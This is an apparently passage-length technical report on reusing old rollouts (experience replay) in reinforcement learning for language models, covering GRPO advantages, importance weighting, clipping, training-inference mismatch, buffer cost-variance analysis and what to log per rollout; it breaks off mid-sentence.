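# Experience replay in reinforcement learning for language models: reusing old rollouts and correcting the distribution mismatch

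## How language models are trained on their own answers, and what changes when old answers are reused

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying things and receiving rewards. In experience replay, the system stores records of its past attempts and trains on them again later. Researchers first used replay with simulated creatures and video games, and more recently with large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants.

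A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to imitate existing text. In a later stage, the model writes its own answers, a checking program or a second model scores them, and an update to the model makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) date the large-scale use of this stage to InstructGPT in 2022, which learned from human preferences. DeepSeek-R1 later showed that rewards from automatic checks can substantially improve mathematical reasoning.

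*Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating answers takes up most of the computation in the most common training method. Yet the system normally uses each answer for one update and then discards it. Keeping answers and training on them again would spread that computation over more updates. But the model changes with every update, so a stored answer comes from an earlier version of the model, while the mathematics of the usual training methods assumes that answers come from the current one.

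### One turn of the loop

Training begins with a prompt, such as a mathematics problem. The model samples a group of answers, and a checker gives each one a reward, often 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. A complete answer together with its reward is a *rollout*. The trainer then computes each rollout's *advantage*, which is how far its reward is above or below a baseline, usually the group's mean. Next, it takes a gradient step, a small change to the model's parameters that raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in rollouts with negative advantage. The process then repeats with new prompts.

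Reinforcement learning treats writing an answer as a chain of decisions. At each step, the model chooses the next token based on the prompt and the text so far. Only this choice is random, because appending a given token to a text has only one possible outcome. The *current policy*, written π, is the model viewed as a probability distribution over next tokens. The reward usually comes only at the end, so the model has to learn perhaps thousands of token choices from a single number.

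The gradient step rests on a short calculation. For a prompt $x$, the trainer wants to raise the expected reward, a sum over every possible answer $y$:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $R$ for the reward. Only π depends on $\theta$, and the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. So

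$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(x,y)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

This is the *policy gradient*. Summing over all possible answers is infeasible, so training samples a few and averages over them. This average estimates the sum only if the answers are sampled from the model with its current parameters, as the subscript $y\sim\pi_\theta$ indicates. An update changes the parameters, so answers sampled before it no longer follow the model's distribution.

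Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the noise in the gradient estimate without changing its expected value. The expected value stays the same because probabilities sum to one, which makes the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ under π zero. This argument, too, holds only for answers sampled from the current policy.

### Four answers, four advantages

The method that most of this literature builds on is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor trained a second network, often as large as the model itself, to supply the baseline. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt:

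$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose one answer in a group of four is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean reward is 0.25, which puts the correct answer 0.75 above the mean and each wrong answer 0.25 below it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, √0.1875 or about 0.433, gives advantages of about 1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one, which sum to zero before rounding.

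Software packages do not all produce these numbers. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of the squared deviations by three instead of four, as statisticians do for a sample, gives a standard deviation of 0.5 and advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. Other methods, including the one Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, do not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are 0.75 and −0.25. This is the first thing to check when comparing learning rates between two codebases, since the same group can produce updates that differ in size by more than a factor of two.

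Every token in the correct answer receives the same advantage, 1.73, including tokens that didn't contribute to the result. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Yoo and colleagues leave such groups out of the buffer.

### Reweighting the words of an older model

Suppose the answers come from an earlier version of the model. The *behaviour policy*, μ, is the model version and inference software that generated a rollout. Data from the current policy is *on-policy*, and data from any other policy is *off-policy*. A three-token vocabulary is enough to show the difference.

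| Token | Probability under μ | Probability under π | Token ratio ρ = π/μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| no | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| maybe | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.33 |

If only "yes" earns a reward of 1, the current policy expects a reward of 0.3. A plain average over the old data gives 0.2, because the older model wrote "yes" less often. Counting each old "yes" 1.5 times gives the correct value, 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. This is *importance weighting*, and the factor of 1.5 is the *token ratio*, ρ. For a whole answer, the exact correction is the product of all its token ratios, called the *sequence weight*, w. Zheng, Lin and colleagues consider the sequence weight usually unworkable because of its range and variance (*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, 2025), so most methods weight each token separately as an approximation.

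Leaving out the weights can bias the update, changing the model even when there is nothing to learn. Suppose all three tokens earn a reward of 1. The model computes its probabilities from a raw score for each token, and the policy gradient pushes the score of "yes" up by 0.7 when "yes" appears and down by 0.3 when another token does. Under the current policy, these pushes cancel on average, since 0.3 × 0.7 equals 0.7 × 0.3. In the old data, "yes" appears only a fifth of the time, so the average push is 0.2 × 0.7 − 0.8 × 0.3 = −0.1. The model would become less likely to produce "yes" even though every token earns the same reward. Including the weights makes the pushes cancel again.

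This spurious push, the *drift*, is central to the account in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026). The drift pulls the model back towards the policy that generated the data where the expected advantage is positive, and pushes it away where the expected advantage is negative. Subtracting the group mean does not remove the drift, because the advantages average to zero across the answers to a prompt but not partway through an answer. Text on the way to a correct result has a positive expected advantage, and text after an error has a negative one.

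Two numbers summarise how far apart the two columns of probabilities lie. *Total variation* (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences, here ½(0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.2, so a fifth of the probability has moved. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL) averages the logarithm of the ratio:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_v \mu(v)\log\frac{\mu(v)}{\pi(v)}\approx 0.157$$

KL depends on the order of its arguments. Averaging under π instead gives 0.121, so a KL value is hard to interpret without knowing its direction. By Pinsker's inequality, TV squared is at most half the KL, and here the two values are 0.04 and 0.079. TV also equals half the average of |ρ − 1| over tokens drawn from μ. Qi and colleagues observe that the ratio of one sampled token therefore gives a noisy, single-sample estimate of how far the policy has moved.

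### Clipping and the GRPO objective

Nothing in the weights stops the model from moving too far on a single batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, warned that taking several steps on the same data with the plain policy gradient is "not well-justified" and often leads to destructively large updates. Their remedy, PPO, limits what each token can contribute once its ratio has left an interval around 1. GRPO inherited the rule. In the notation used here, its objective for a group of $G$ rollouts is

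$$\underset{i}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \ \underset{t}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \ \min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

where the inner mean runs over the tokens $t$ of rollout $i$, the outer one over the rollouts in the group, and $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. *DeepSeekMath* also subtracts a penalty on the KL between π and a fixed reference model. That penalty restrains the model over the whole run and has no bearing on whether the data is old.

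Suppose a token from the correct answer in the four-answer group, with advantage 1.73, has reached a ratio of 1.5. The unclipped term is 2.60 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08. The minimum is 2.08, which doesn't depend on the parameters, so the token contributes no gradient. Its probability has already risen by more than a fifth, and raising it further would not increase the objective. If the same token came from a wrong answer, with advantage −0.58, the two terms would be −0.87 and −0.69. The minimum would be the unclipped −0.87, so the update would lower the token's probability. *Clipping* therefore removes a token's gradient only when its ratio has left the interval in the direction the update pushes, and it does not pull the ratio back.

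Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1. The average score was 0.82 with $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. Without clipping or any other limit, it was −0.39, worse than the random policy, largely because of one task. The policies were tiny networks controlling joints, so these results support using some limit but are weak evidence for which limit suits a language model with a vocabulary of a hundred thousand tokens.

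Notation varies across the original papers. *DeepSeekMath* and the PPO paper write the denominator of ρ as an "old" policy, and *DeepSeekMath* uses μ for the number of updates on each batch. Yoo and colleagues use μ, with a subscript, for the mean reward of a group.

### Why "on-policy" training is only nearly so

Yang and colleagues class PPO and GRPO as on-policy methods because the importance ratio corrects only a minor shift within one round of training. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026), Tian, Xie and Wei describe the same practice but write that standard GRPO implementations are almost never strictly on-policy. Three things can make the model that generates the answers differ from the model being trained.

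*Lag* is the number of model updates between generating a rollout and training on it. Many systems generate and train at the same time to keep all the processors busy, so the generator uses the weights from the last synchronisation while the trainer continues to update the model. The generator can also switch to newer weights partway through a long answer, so that different versions of the model produce different parts of it. Systems with a replay buffer add lag deliberately by storing rollouts for later training.

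Making several updates on one batch has a similar effect, even when the generator and the trainer take strict turns. Generating in bulk is efficient, so trainers commonly split a large batch into mini-batches and update after each. Tian and colleagues give four as a typical number of mini-batches, which makes the last one three updates old when the trainer uses it. A trainer can also go through the whole batch more than once, as the published GRPO algorithm allows. The *DeepSeekMath* run made only one update after each round of generation, so the old and current policies were identical when the trainer computed the gradient. Every ratio was therefore 1, and the clipping rule had no effect.

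The two models differ even when their weights are identical, because they run on different software. An inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang generates the answers, and a separate training system computes the gradients. According to *Miles v0.1* (2026), the two systems differ in their routines for attention and matrix multiplication, how they combine operations, and the shapes of their batches. Each difference changes the last bits of floating-point results. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, amplify the effect because a rounding difference can send a token to a different sub-network. This report calls the resulting gap the *training-inference mismatch*, although Li and colleagues use that term for the whole distance between π and μ, including the part caused by lag.

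Zheng and colleagues separate the software's share of the token ratio from the share due to updates. They insert a third probability, the one the training software gives to the token with the *old* weights:

$$\rho=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu}}_{\text{software}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{updates}}$$

If the engine recorded 0.20 for "yes" and the trainer computes 0.21 at the same weights, the ratio of 1.5 is the product of 1.05 from software differences and about 1.43 from learning. Lag and repeated updates both contribute to the second factor.

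Li and colleagues found that the mismatch from software stays roughly constant over a run, whereas the mismatch from updates grows, because stale data biases an update and the biased update moves the model further from the data. They trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, for 40 steps on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Its accuracy began at 8.2% and reached 46.5% with on-policy training. With the uncorrected policy gradient and a generator that stored its weights in coarse 8-bit form, it reached 26.4%. With a generator that kept its initial weights for all 40 steps, accuracy fell to 0.2%. These were harsh conditions, since forty updates without synchronisation is a lot at their learning rate and 8-bit weights widen the software gap well beyond ordinary rounding. The on-policy run also used a separate inference engine, but at normal precision, so ordinary rounding differences did little harm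 there.

Engineers can now remove the software gap with little slowdown in some configurations. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a trainer that reproduces every recorded log-probability bit for bit at 1.03 times the usual generation time per token. The other factor, the difference between policy versions, remains because consistent software routines "do not make different policy versions interchangeable" (*AReaL-TIK*, 2026).

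### Replay before language models

In *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, Lin (1992) named experience replay. His learner was a simulated creature that had to find food and escape moving enemies. The standard algorithms adjusted its networks once for each experience and then discarded it. Lin thought this was wasteful when some experiences were rare and others painful to obtain.

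Lin tried replay with two kinds of learner, and the first was more sensitive to old data. The *adaptive heuristic critic* keeps a policy and an estimate of how well that policy will do from each situation. It worked best when Lin replayed only actions that the current policy would still choose with a probability of at least 0.2. *Q-learning* estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It performed about the same with thresholds of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and got worse only when Lin removed the filter entirely.

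The reason lies in what each method averages over. Q-learning moves its estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the situation that followed, and $\gamma$ a discount on the future. The environment determines $r$ and $s'$ once the action is taken, whichever policy took it. The learner recomputes the maximum with its newest estimates each time. A ten-year-old record of a chess move and its consequence is still correct if the rules have not changed. The policy gradient averages over the policy's own choices, and a record of those goes out of date as soon as the policy changes.

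Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built on that difference. Their deep Q-network, or DQN, learned to play seven video games from raw pixels, storing the last million frames for replay. Replay let each step contribute to many updates, and random sampling broke up the strong correlation between neighbouring frames. It also dampened the feedback loop in which the current policy determines the next training data. Replay requires off-policy learning, which they gave as a reason for choosing Q-learning. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, sampled steps more often when the network's prediction error on them was larger, and beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 games. They also used importance weights, but these correct for the uneven sampling, whereas ρ corrects for a change of policy.

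Value-based methods tolerate old data but have other drawbacks. Yang and colleagues point to the "deadly triad", in which off-policy data, a neural network, and the updating of estimates from other estimates can together make the values diverge. For language models, a value network also takes a great deal of memory, and few researchers have tried the approach.

Replay for language models has mostly been added to policy-gradient methods, where it fits less well. According to Yoo and colleagues, it is difficult there because the policy changes quickly with each update and because a stored rollout's advantage can't be updated without regenerating its whole group. Suppose a model used to solve a problem one time in four and now solves it three times in four. A stored correct answer still has an advantage of 0.75 over its old group mean, but at the current success rate it should be 0.25. Token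 probability ratios don't correct this error. Buffers for language models therefore tend to discard rollouts after a few steps or mix them with fresh ones.

### Age and number of uses

A rollout can be very old when it is first used for training. The four cases below differ widely in both how old the rollouts are and how many times each one is used.

| Training set-up | Greatest age at use | Average uses |
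|---|---|---|
| DQN, as later studies describe it | 250,000 updates | 8 |
| GRPO with four mini-batches per batch | 3 updates | 1 |
| Staged GRPO of Tian and colleagues | 1,023 updates | 1 |
| Buffer of Yoo and colleagues | 10 training steps | about 1.5 |

DQN made one update for every four new steps of play, so its memory of a million steps held steps from the last 250,000 updates. Each update drew 32 steps, so each step was used eight times on average. Tian and colleagues generate enough rollouts at once for 1,024 updates and use each rollout once. Yoo and colleagues add one replayed rollout for every two new ones.

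Researchers use the term *replay ratio* for several of these quantities. In this report it means the average number of times the trainer uses a rollout. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the number of updates per step of experience, which makes DQN's ratio 0.25. Yoo and colleagues define it as the number of replayed rollouts per fresh one, which is 0.5 in their main experiments.

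As an answer ages, its token ratios move away from 1. An importance weight can address this, but not the overfitting to chance outcomes that can occur when the model trains on the same samples repeatedly. In Lin's example, an action brings a heavy penalty 80% of the time, but the learner happens to escape it once, trains on that escape over and over, and comes to treat the action as safe.

Fedus and colleagues varied the age of the data separately from the size of the buffer, using Rainbow, a descendant of DQN, on 14 Atari games. With a million stored steps, raising the age of the oldest data from 250,000 to 2.5 million updates cut the median score by 57%. Keeping the age at 250,000 updates and storing ten million steps raised the median score by 18%. Two games with very rare rewards were exceptions, and their scores fell when the largest buffer held only recent data. These results are for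 Q-learning, and the numbers will not carry over to language models, but they show that enlarging a buffer and keeping older data can have opposite effects.

Age is only a proxy for the distance between π and μ, which is what matters. Fedus and colleagues point out that a policy cycling through a few behaviours can return to the one that produced its old data. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) tests the distance directly in GRPO and accepts a stored group only if the distance is small enough. Acceptance fell sharply with age, but the test also rejected some of the youngest groups in the buffer.

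## Deciding whether reuse is worth it

Replaying a rollout saves the computation needed to generate a new one, but it usually makes the update slightly worse. A run on fresh data will normally be ahead after the same number of updates, but a run with replay makes more updates with the same amount of computation and may be ahead on that basis. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* (Arnal, Cabannes et al., 2026) argues for comparing runs at equal computation. It concludes that strictly on-policy training is wasteful when generation requires a lot of computation, and derives how many times a trainer should use each rollout.

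### What a rollout costs

Let $c$ be the compute needed to generate a rollout divided by the compute needed to train on it once. If each rollout is used once and generation takes a share $s$ of the total compute, then $c=s/(1-s)$. Arnal and colleagues put $s$ at over 80% in some modern systems, which makes $c$ greater than 4 in those systems.

Using each rollout $y$ times on average reduces the compute per training pass, including its share of generation, from $1+c$ to $1+c/y$. Using every rollout twice saves 40% at $c=4$ (from 5 to 3) but only 25% at $c=1$ (from 2 to 1.5).

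In many training runs, generation's share is well below 80%. According to *SortedRL* (2026), generation can take 70% of the computation with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, so $c$ is about 2.3. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports an average of 64% of step time for Qwen2.5-7B, so $c$ is about 1.8. For the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports at least 50%, so $c$ may be as low as 1. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) attributes such differences to model size, task, group size, the spread of answer lengths, the time needed to check answers and system design. Anyone considering replay therefore has to measure $c$ on their own system.

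The time spent on generation can overstate how much time replay would save. *EfficientRollout* describes a generation phase for Llama-3.1-8B in which 99% of the rollouts were complete within 30 seconds, but the last one took about 123. The hardware therefore spent about three quarters of the phase on the last 1% of rollouts. Halving the number of rollouts would not halve the time, because the phase would still last until the longest one finished. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* also found that generation time grows in proportion to the number of rollouts only above a certain batch size. Where idle processors account for most of the generation time, running generation and training at the same time is a more direct remedy than replay.

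### A buffer between generation and training

In the system that Arnal and colleagues study, some processors, the inference workers, generate rollouts while others, the trainers, update the model. Without a buffer, the trainers take each rollout from a queue and discard it after one use. Both groups stay busy only if the ratio of inference workers to trainers equals $c$.

With a buffer, the workers keep adding rollouts, which replace the oldest ones. The trainers draw rollouts at random without removing them, so they don't have to wait for new ones. An engineer can then move processors from generation to training, which lowers the ratio of workers to trainers to $c/y$. In one of the paper's settings, five workers and three trainers replaced six workers and two trainers. If the original split was balanced, $c$ was 3 and the new split used each rollout 1.8 times on average. Three trainers also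 make 50% more updates than two in the same time.

Three quantities describe the buffer. Between updates, the workers add $R$ fresh rollouts. The buffer holds $N$ rollouts, and each update draws a batch of $B$. A rollout therefore stays for $N/R$ updates, which is the buffer's *horizon*, $x$. Each update draws it with probability $B/N$, so its average number of uses is $y=B/R$. (Here $x$ and $y$ no longer stand for a prompt and an answer.)

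### Why old and repeated rollouts add noise

The analysis makes three assumptions about the gradient:

- It changes smoothly, so a small change in the parameters cannot change it by much.
- The bias of a stored rollout's gradient is at most a constant, κ, times the distance the parameters have moved since the rollout was generated.
- The noise in a rollout's gradient grows with its age, and the errors of different rollouts can be correlated. Training on one rollout changes the model that writes the later ones, so they are not independent samples.

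Write $\bar\sigma^2(x)$ for the average noise of one rollout in a buffer with horizon $x$, and $q$ for the strength of the correlation. The paper uses μ for $c$ and ρ for $q$, which have other meanings here. The variance of an update is then at most

$$V=\bar\sigma^2(x)\left(\frac1B+\frac1N+\frac qR\right)$$

The term $1/B$ is ordinary sampling noise, which a larger batch reduces. The term $1/N$ reflects the limited variety in the buffer, since a large batch from a small buffer repeats the same rollouts. The last term depends on the supply of fresh rollouts, and neither a larger batch nor a larger buffer reduces it.

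### The best number of uses

An update costs $B+cR$, or $R(y+c)$, measured in training passes over one rollout. With a fixed budget and a small learning rate, halving the variance of each update is worth as much as making twice as many updates. The best design therefore minimises cost times variance, and in that product $R$ cancels:

$$\bar\sigma^2(x)\,(c+y)\left(\frac1y+\frac1x+q\right)$$

For a given horizon, only two terms depend on $y$ once the brackets are multiplied out. These are $c/y$, which falls with more uses, and $y(q+1/x)$, which rises. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives

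$$-\frac{c}{y^2}+q+\frac1x=0\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad y=\sqrt{\frac{c}{q+1/x}}$$

For illustration, suppose the horizon $x$ is 20 updates and $q$ is 0.05, so that $q+1/x=0.1$. The best number of uses is then √40, or about 6.3, when $c=4$, and √10, or about 3.2, when $c=1$. If generation takes four times the resources, the best number of uses only doubles, because it grows with the square root of $c$.

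The table gives cost times variance for several choices of $y$, leaving out the common factor $\bar\sigma^2(20)$. Lower is better.

| Uses per rollout | Cost × variance at c = 4 | Cost × variance at c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 3.60 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 3.03 | 1.73 |
| 6 | 2.67 | 1.87 |
| 10 | 2.80 | 2.20 |
| 20 | 3.60 | 3.15 |

The minimum is broad. At $c=4$, using each rollout four to ten times comes within about 5% of the best value, and going from one use to two gives two thirds of the possible gain. At $c=1$, using each rollout ten times is no better than using it once.

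These rows all assume the same buffer, but whether to use a buffer at all also depends on how much noise old data adds. Without a buffer, and ignoring correlation, the product is $1+c$ times the noise of a fresh rollout. At $c=4$ that is 5 times the fresh noise, compared with 2.66 times $\bar\sigma^2(20)$ for the best replay, so replay is better as long as the stored rollouts are less than about 1.9 times as noisy as fresh ones. At $c=1$ the limit falls to about 1.15.

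The same reasoning applies to the horizon. A longer horizon makes the buffer more varied but fills it with older rollouts. At $c=4$ and $q=0.05$, with $y$ adjusted for each horizon, extending the horizon from 5 updates to 20 is worthwhile if it raises the average noise by less than 50%. Extending it beyond 20, by any amount, is worthwhile only if the noise rises by less than 27%.

### What the model leaves out

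The result depends heavily on $q$ and on how fast the noise grows with age, both of which have to be estimated and can change during a run. If $q$ were 0.5 instead of 0.05, the best number of uses at $c=4$ would fall from 6.3 to 2.7. The growth of the noise determines whether replay is worthwhile at all, and it depends on the learning rate, the loss and the length of the answers. An engineer can estimate this growth by freezing a checkpoint and computing gradients on stored rollouts of different ages, and can estimate $q$ by comparing the variance of whole batches with the variance that independent rollouts would give.

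The formula for $y$ also ignores bias, because it describes the limit of a very small learning rate, in which the model hardly changes while a rollout is in the buffer. At realistic rates, the supporting proof requires the product of horizon, learning rate and κ to stay below about 0.35, so doubling the horizon may mean halving the learning rate. The theory concerns the size of the gradient and doesn't predict collapse or accuracy on new problems.

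Tian, Su and colleagues (2026), in *ReFlow*, a training system built around replay, keep the bias in a simpler calculation. Suppose an update gives weight $a$ to the replayed data and $1-a$ to the unused data. If their errors are uncorrelated, the expected squared error of the combined gradient is at most

$$(1-a)^2v_F+a^2(v_R+\Delta^2)$$

where $v_F$ and $v_R$ are the variances of the gradients from unused and replayed data, and Δ is the largest possible bias of the replayed one. The best weight is $v_F/(v_F+v_R+\Delta^2)$, unless the batch contains too little replayed data to reach it. When the two variances and the squared bias are equal, that weight is a third. It is never zero, so this argument always favours a little replay over none. But the argument needs the errors to be uncorrelated, and correlation is what $q$ stands for in the other model. It also holds the amount of fresh data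 fixed, whereas a team that wants to save money will generate less.

### Experiments at equal computation

Arnal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a replay buffer on MATH, a set of competition math problems. Replay slightly lowered accuracy per update but raised accuracy per unit of computation. With a well-chosen buffer, the model reached the same accuracy as it did without one, with up to about 40% less computation. That saving is the best among the settings they tried, and finding the right settings takes tuning runs, which also use computation.

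Larger buffers made learning slower but more stable. Runs without replay often peaked and then collapsed, while runs with replay collapsed later or not at all, and some reached a higher peak. The proposed explanation is that older rollouts make the training data more varied and keep the model from overfitting to its own latest answers. Part of the benefit may come from slower learning, since a lower learning rate can also postpone collapse.

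Replay also improved pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, more than it improved the accuracy of a single answer. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of answers a model gives, so extra attempts help less. For a model that will make several attempts at each problem, the gain in pass@k could matter more than the compute saved.

Tian, Su and colleagues consider this evidence limited in scale and scope. In their own first attempt, they trained Qwen3-4B with a fixed fraction of each batch taken from the previous step, and it learned more slowly and ended at a lower level than without replay. They then capped replayed rollouts at half of each batch, gave them half the usual weight in the loss and kept only rollouts from the latest two versions of the model. When replay is at its cap, each rollout is used twice on average and replayed rollouts make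 up a third of the total weight in the loss.

With those limits, the system processed 1.19 to 2.06 times as many tokens per second as three other systems on mathematics problems, with comparable rewards during training. The tests used models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and up to 128 GPUs. These speedups are weaker evidence for replay than they appear, because the count includes replayed tokens, which don't have to be generated again, and the system also moves GPUs between generation and training as demand changes. The curves of reward against time are more informative. On 32 GPUs, the 8-billion-parameter model reached a comparable reward substantially earlier than with the other systems, although reward on training problems is a weaker test than accuracy on new ones.

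*REVO* (2026) takes reuse further in distillation, where a small model learns from a larger one's judgement of every token. Each answer therefore carries more information than it would with a single reward at the end. Making ten updates on each batch of answers cut generation's share of a step from about 70% to 32%. Each step took just over twice as long, but 50 steps in 5.5 hours produced a better model than 200 ordinary steps in 10 hours. The method also chooses what to reuse, so the result doesn't show that ten plain repetitions would work, especially with only one reward per answer.

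### Falling accuracy with more updates per batch

Other results look less favourable. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a new method for reweighting old tokens. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with 4, 8 and 16 updates per batch of rollouts, using GRPO and two variants, DAPO, which lets token probabilities rise further before clipping, and GSPO, which clips whole answers. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks without the new method.

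| Updates per batch | GRPO | DAPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49.05% | 51.24% | 52.44% |
| 8 | 49.14% | 51.54% | 50.12% |
| 16 | 48.58% | 48.81% | 49.03% |

Accuracy was lower with 16 updates than with 4 for all three algorithms, by 0.5 points for GRPO, 2.4 for DAPO and 3.4 for GSPO. GRPO and DAPO did marginally better with 8 updates than with 4, and GRPO's drop at 16 is small enough that it could be chance.

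Li, Li and colleagues describe this as a test of reusing rollouts, but their settings suggest that it measured only the effect of lag. The batch grew in proportion to the number of updates made on it, each update used 256 prompts, and every run made 1,600 updates. On those figures, each rollout was used once, and all the runs generated about the same number. Older data therefore hurt performance without reducing the amount of generation. This result is consistent with the lower accuracy per update that Arnal and colleagues found, but it leaves open whether replay performs better at equal computation.

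### When to reuse and when to generate

A pair of trial runs can answer that for a particular system. One run uses fresh data and the other uses each rollout $y$ times, and both continue until they reach the same accuracy on problems kept out of training. Reuse has saved computation if the second run needed fewer than

$$\frac{1+c}{1+c/y}$$

times as many updates as the first. With two uses per rollout, the limit is 1.67 at $c=4$, 1.47 at $c=1.8$ and 1.33 at $c=1$.

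Reuse is most likely to pass this test when answers are long, when the model works through many steps with tools, or when checking an answer takes a lot of time or compute. Reused rollouts also have to replace newly generated ones. RePO, an earlier replay method, adds updates on old rollouts to the usual updates. Tian, Su and colleagues note that it sometimes beats on-policy GRPO but takes about 15% longer to train. The buffer of Yoo and colleagues also adds to the fresh rollouts instead of replacing them, so it has to improve accuracy enough to justify the extra compute.

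Fresh data is the better choice when generation takes half the computation or less and stored rollouts quickly become noisier. It is also better when the processors that replay frees cannot be used for training, or when batches are so small that generating fewer answers saves no time. If $c$ is high but $q$ and the growth of noise are unknown, two uses per rollout and a short horizon are a sensible first trial. Under the illustrative values above, the second use brings most of the gain, and a short horizon limits the damage if old rollouts are worse than expected.

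## Recording the probabilities that generated each answer

To reuse a rollout, the trainer needs each token's probability under μ, which is the denominator of the token ratio. The inference engine computes this probability while generating the answer, and saving it takes a few bytes per token. Otherwise, the trainer has to recompute it from the old weights, if they still exist, and the result is only approximate.

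### What to store with each rollout

| Item | Reason for storing it |
|---|---|
| Token numbers, not only the text | Converting text back into tokens can produce a different sequence |
| Log-probability of each token, from the distribution that the engine sampled | It is the denominator of ρ |
| Version of the weights, for each token | Weights can change partway through an answer |
| Reward, and the group's mean, standard deviation and size | The trainer needs them to recompute or check the advantage |
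| Which answers the system dropped or postponed | Selecting by reward or length changes the data in a way that token ratios cannot correct |

The second item is easy to get wrong, as Li and colleagues point out, because engines often sample from an altered distribution. Suppose μ gives "yes", "no" and "maybe" probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, as in the earlier example. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.8 keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 0.8, which here are "no" and "maybe", and rescales their probabilities to 0.625 and 0.375. If π gives "no" a probability of 0.6, the correct ratio is 0.6/0.625 = 0.96. If the engine logs the original 0.5 instead, the ratio comes out as 1.2. Reweighting can't correct for the missing "yes" because it is never sampled, so it is safer to sample from the full distribution.

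### Why the trainer computes a different number

Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects the result. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2, because the format has no 2.5 and rounds it down. The 16-bit formats used in training have the same problem on a smaller scale. BF16, the most common, has no number between 1 and about 1.0078.

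*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling et al., 2026) points out that differences between the two systems' kernels (the low-level routines that run on a GPU) are only one cause of the mismatch. A single kernel can also split its sums differently when the batch size changes, so rerunning the same engine later with other answers in the batch can give slightly different probabilities.

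The inference engine and the trainer assign nearly the same probability to most tokens. In training batches from Qwen3-1.7B, the average difference in log-probability was small, but the largest was close to 1, which is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. In an example from Qwen3-8B, the model continued "The problem states" with "that" on the inference engine, while the most likely next token on the trainer was a colon with line breaks.

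The gap is wider with quantized samplers, which store numbers in 8 bits or fewer to generate faster. Li and colleagues measured a gap of about 0.02 nats (natural-log units) per token with an 8-bit sampler, compared with less than 0.001 with an ordinary BF16 sampler.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, recorded which experts the training and inference systems chose at 6,000 positions in a 24-layer mixture-of-experts model. The systems chose different experts in 3.69 layers on average, and they agreed in every layer at only 8% of positions. Among the most likely next tokens, log-probabilities differed by more than 0.5 in 9.9% of cases, compared with 0.003% in a model without experts.

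### How small differences add up

The sequence weight multiplies the token ratios, so their logarithms add up over an answer. Random errors partly cancel, but there is also a systematic part, because the average of log(π/μ) over tokens drawn from μ is

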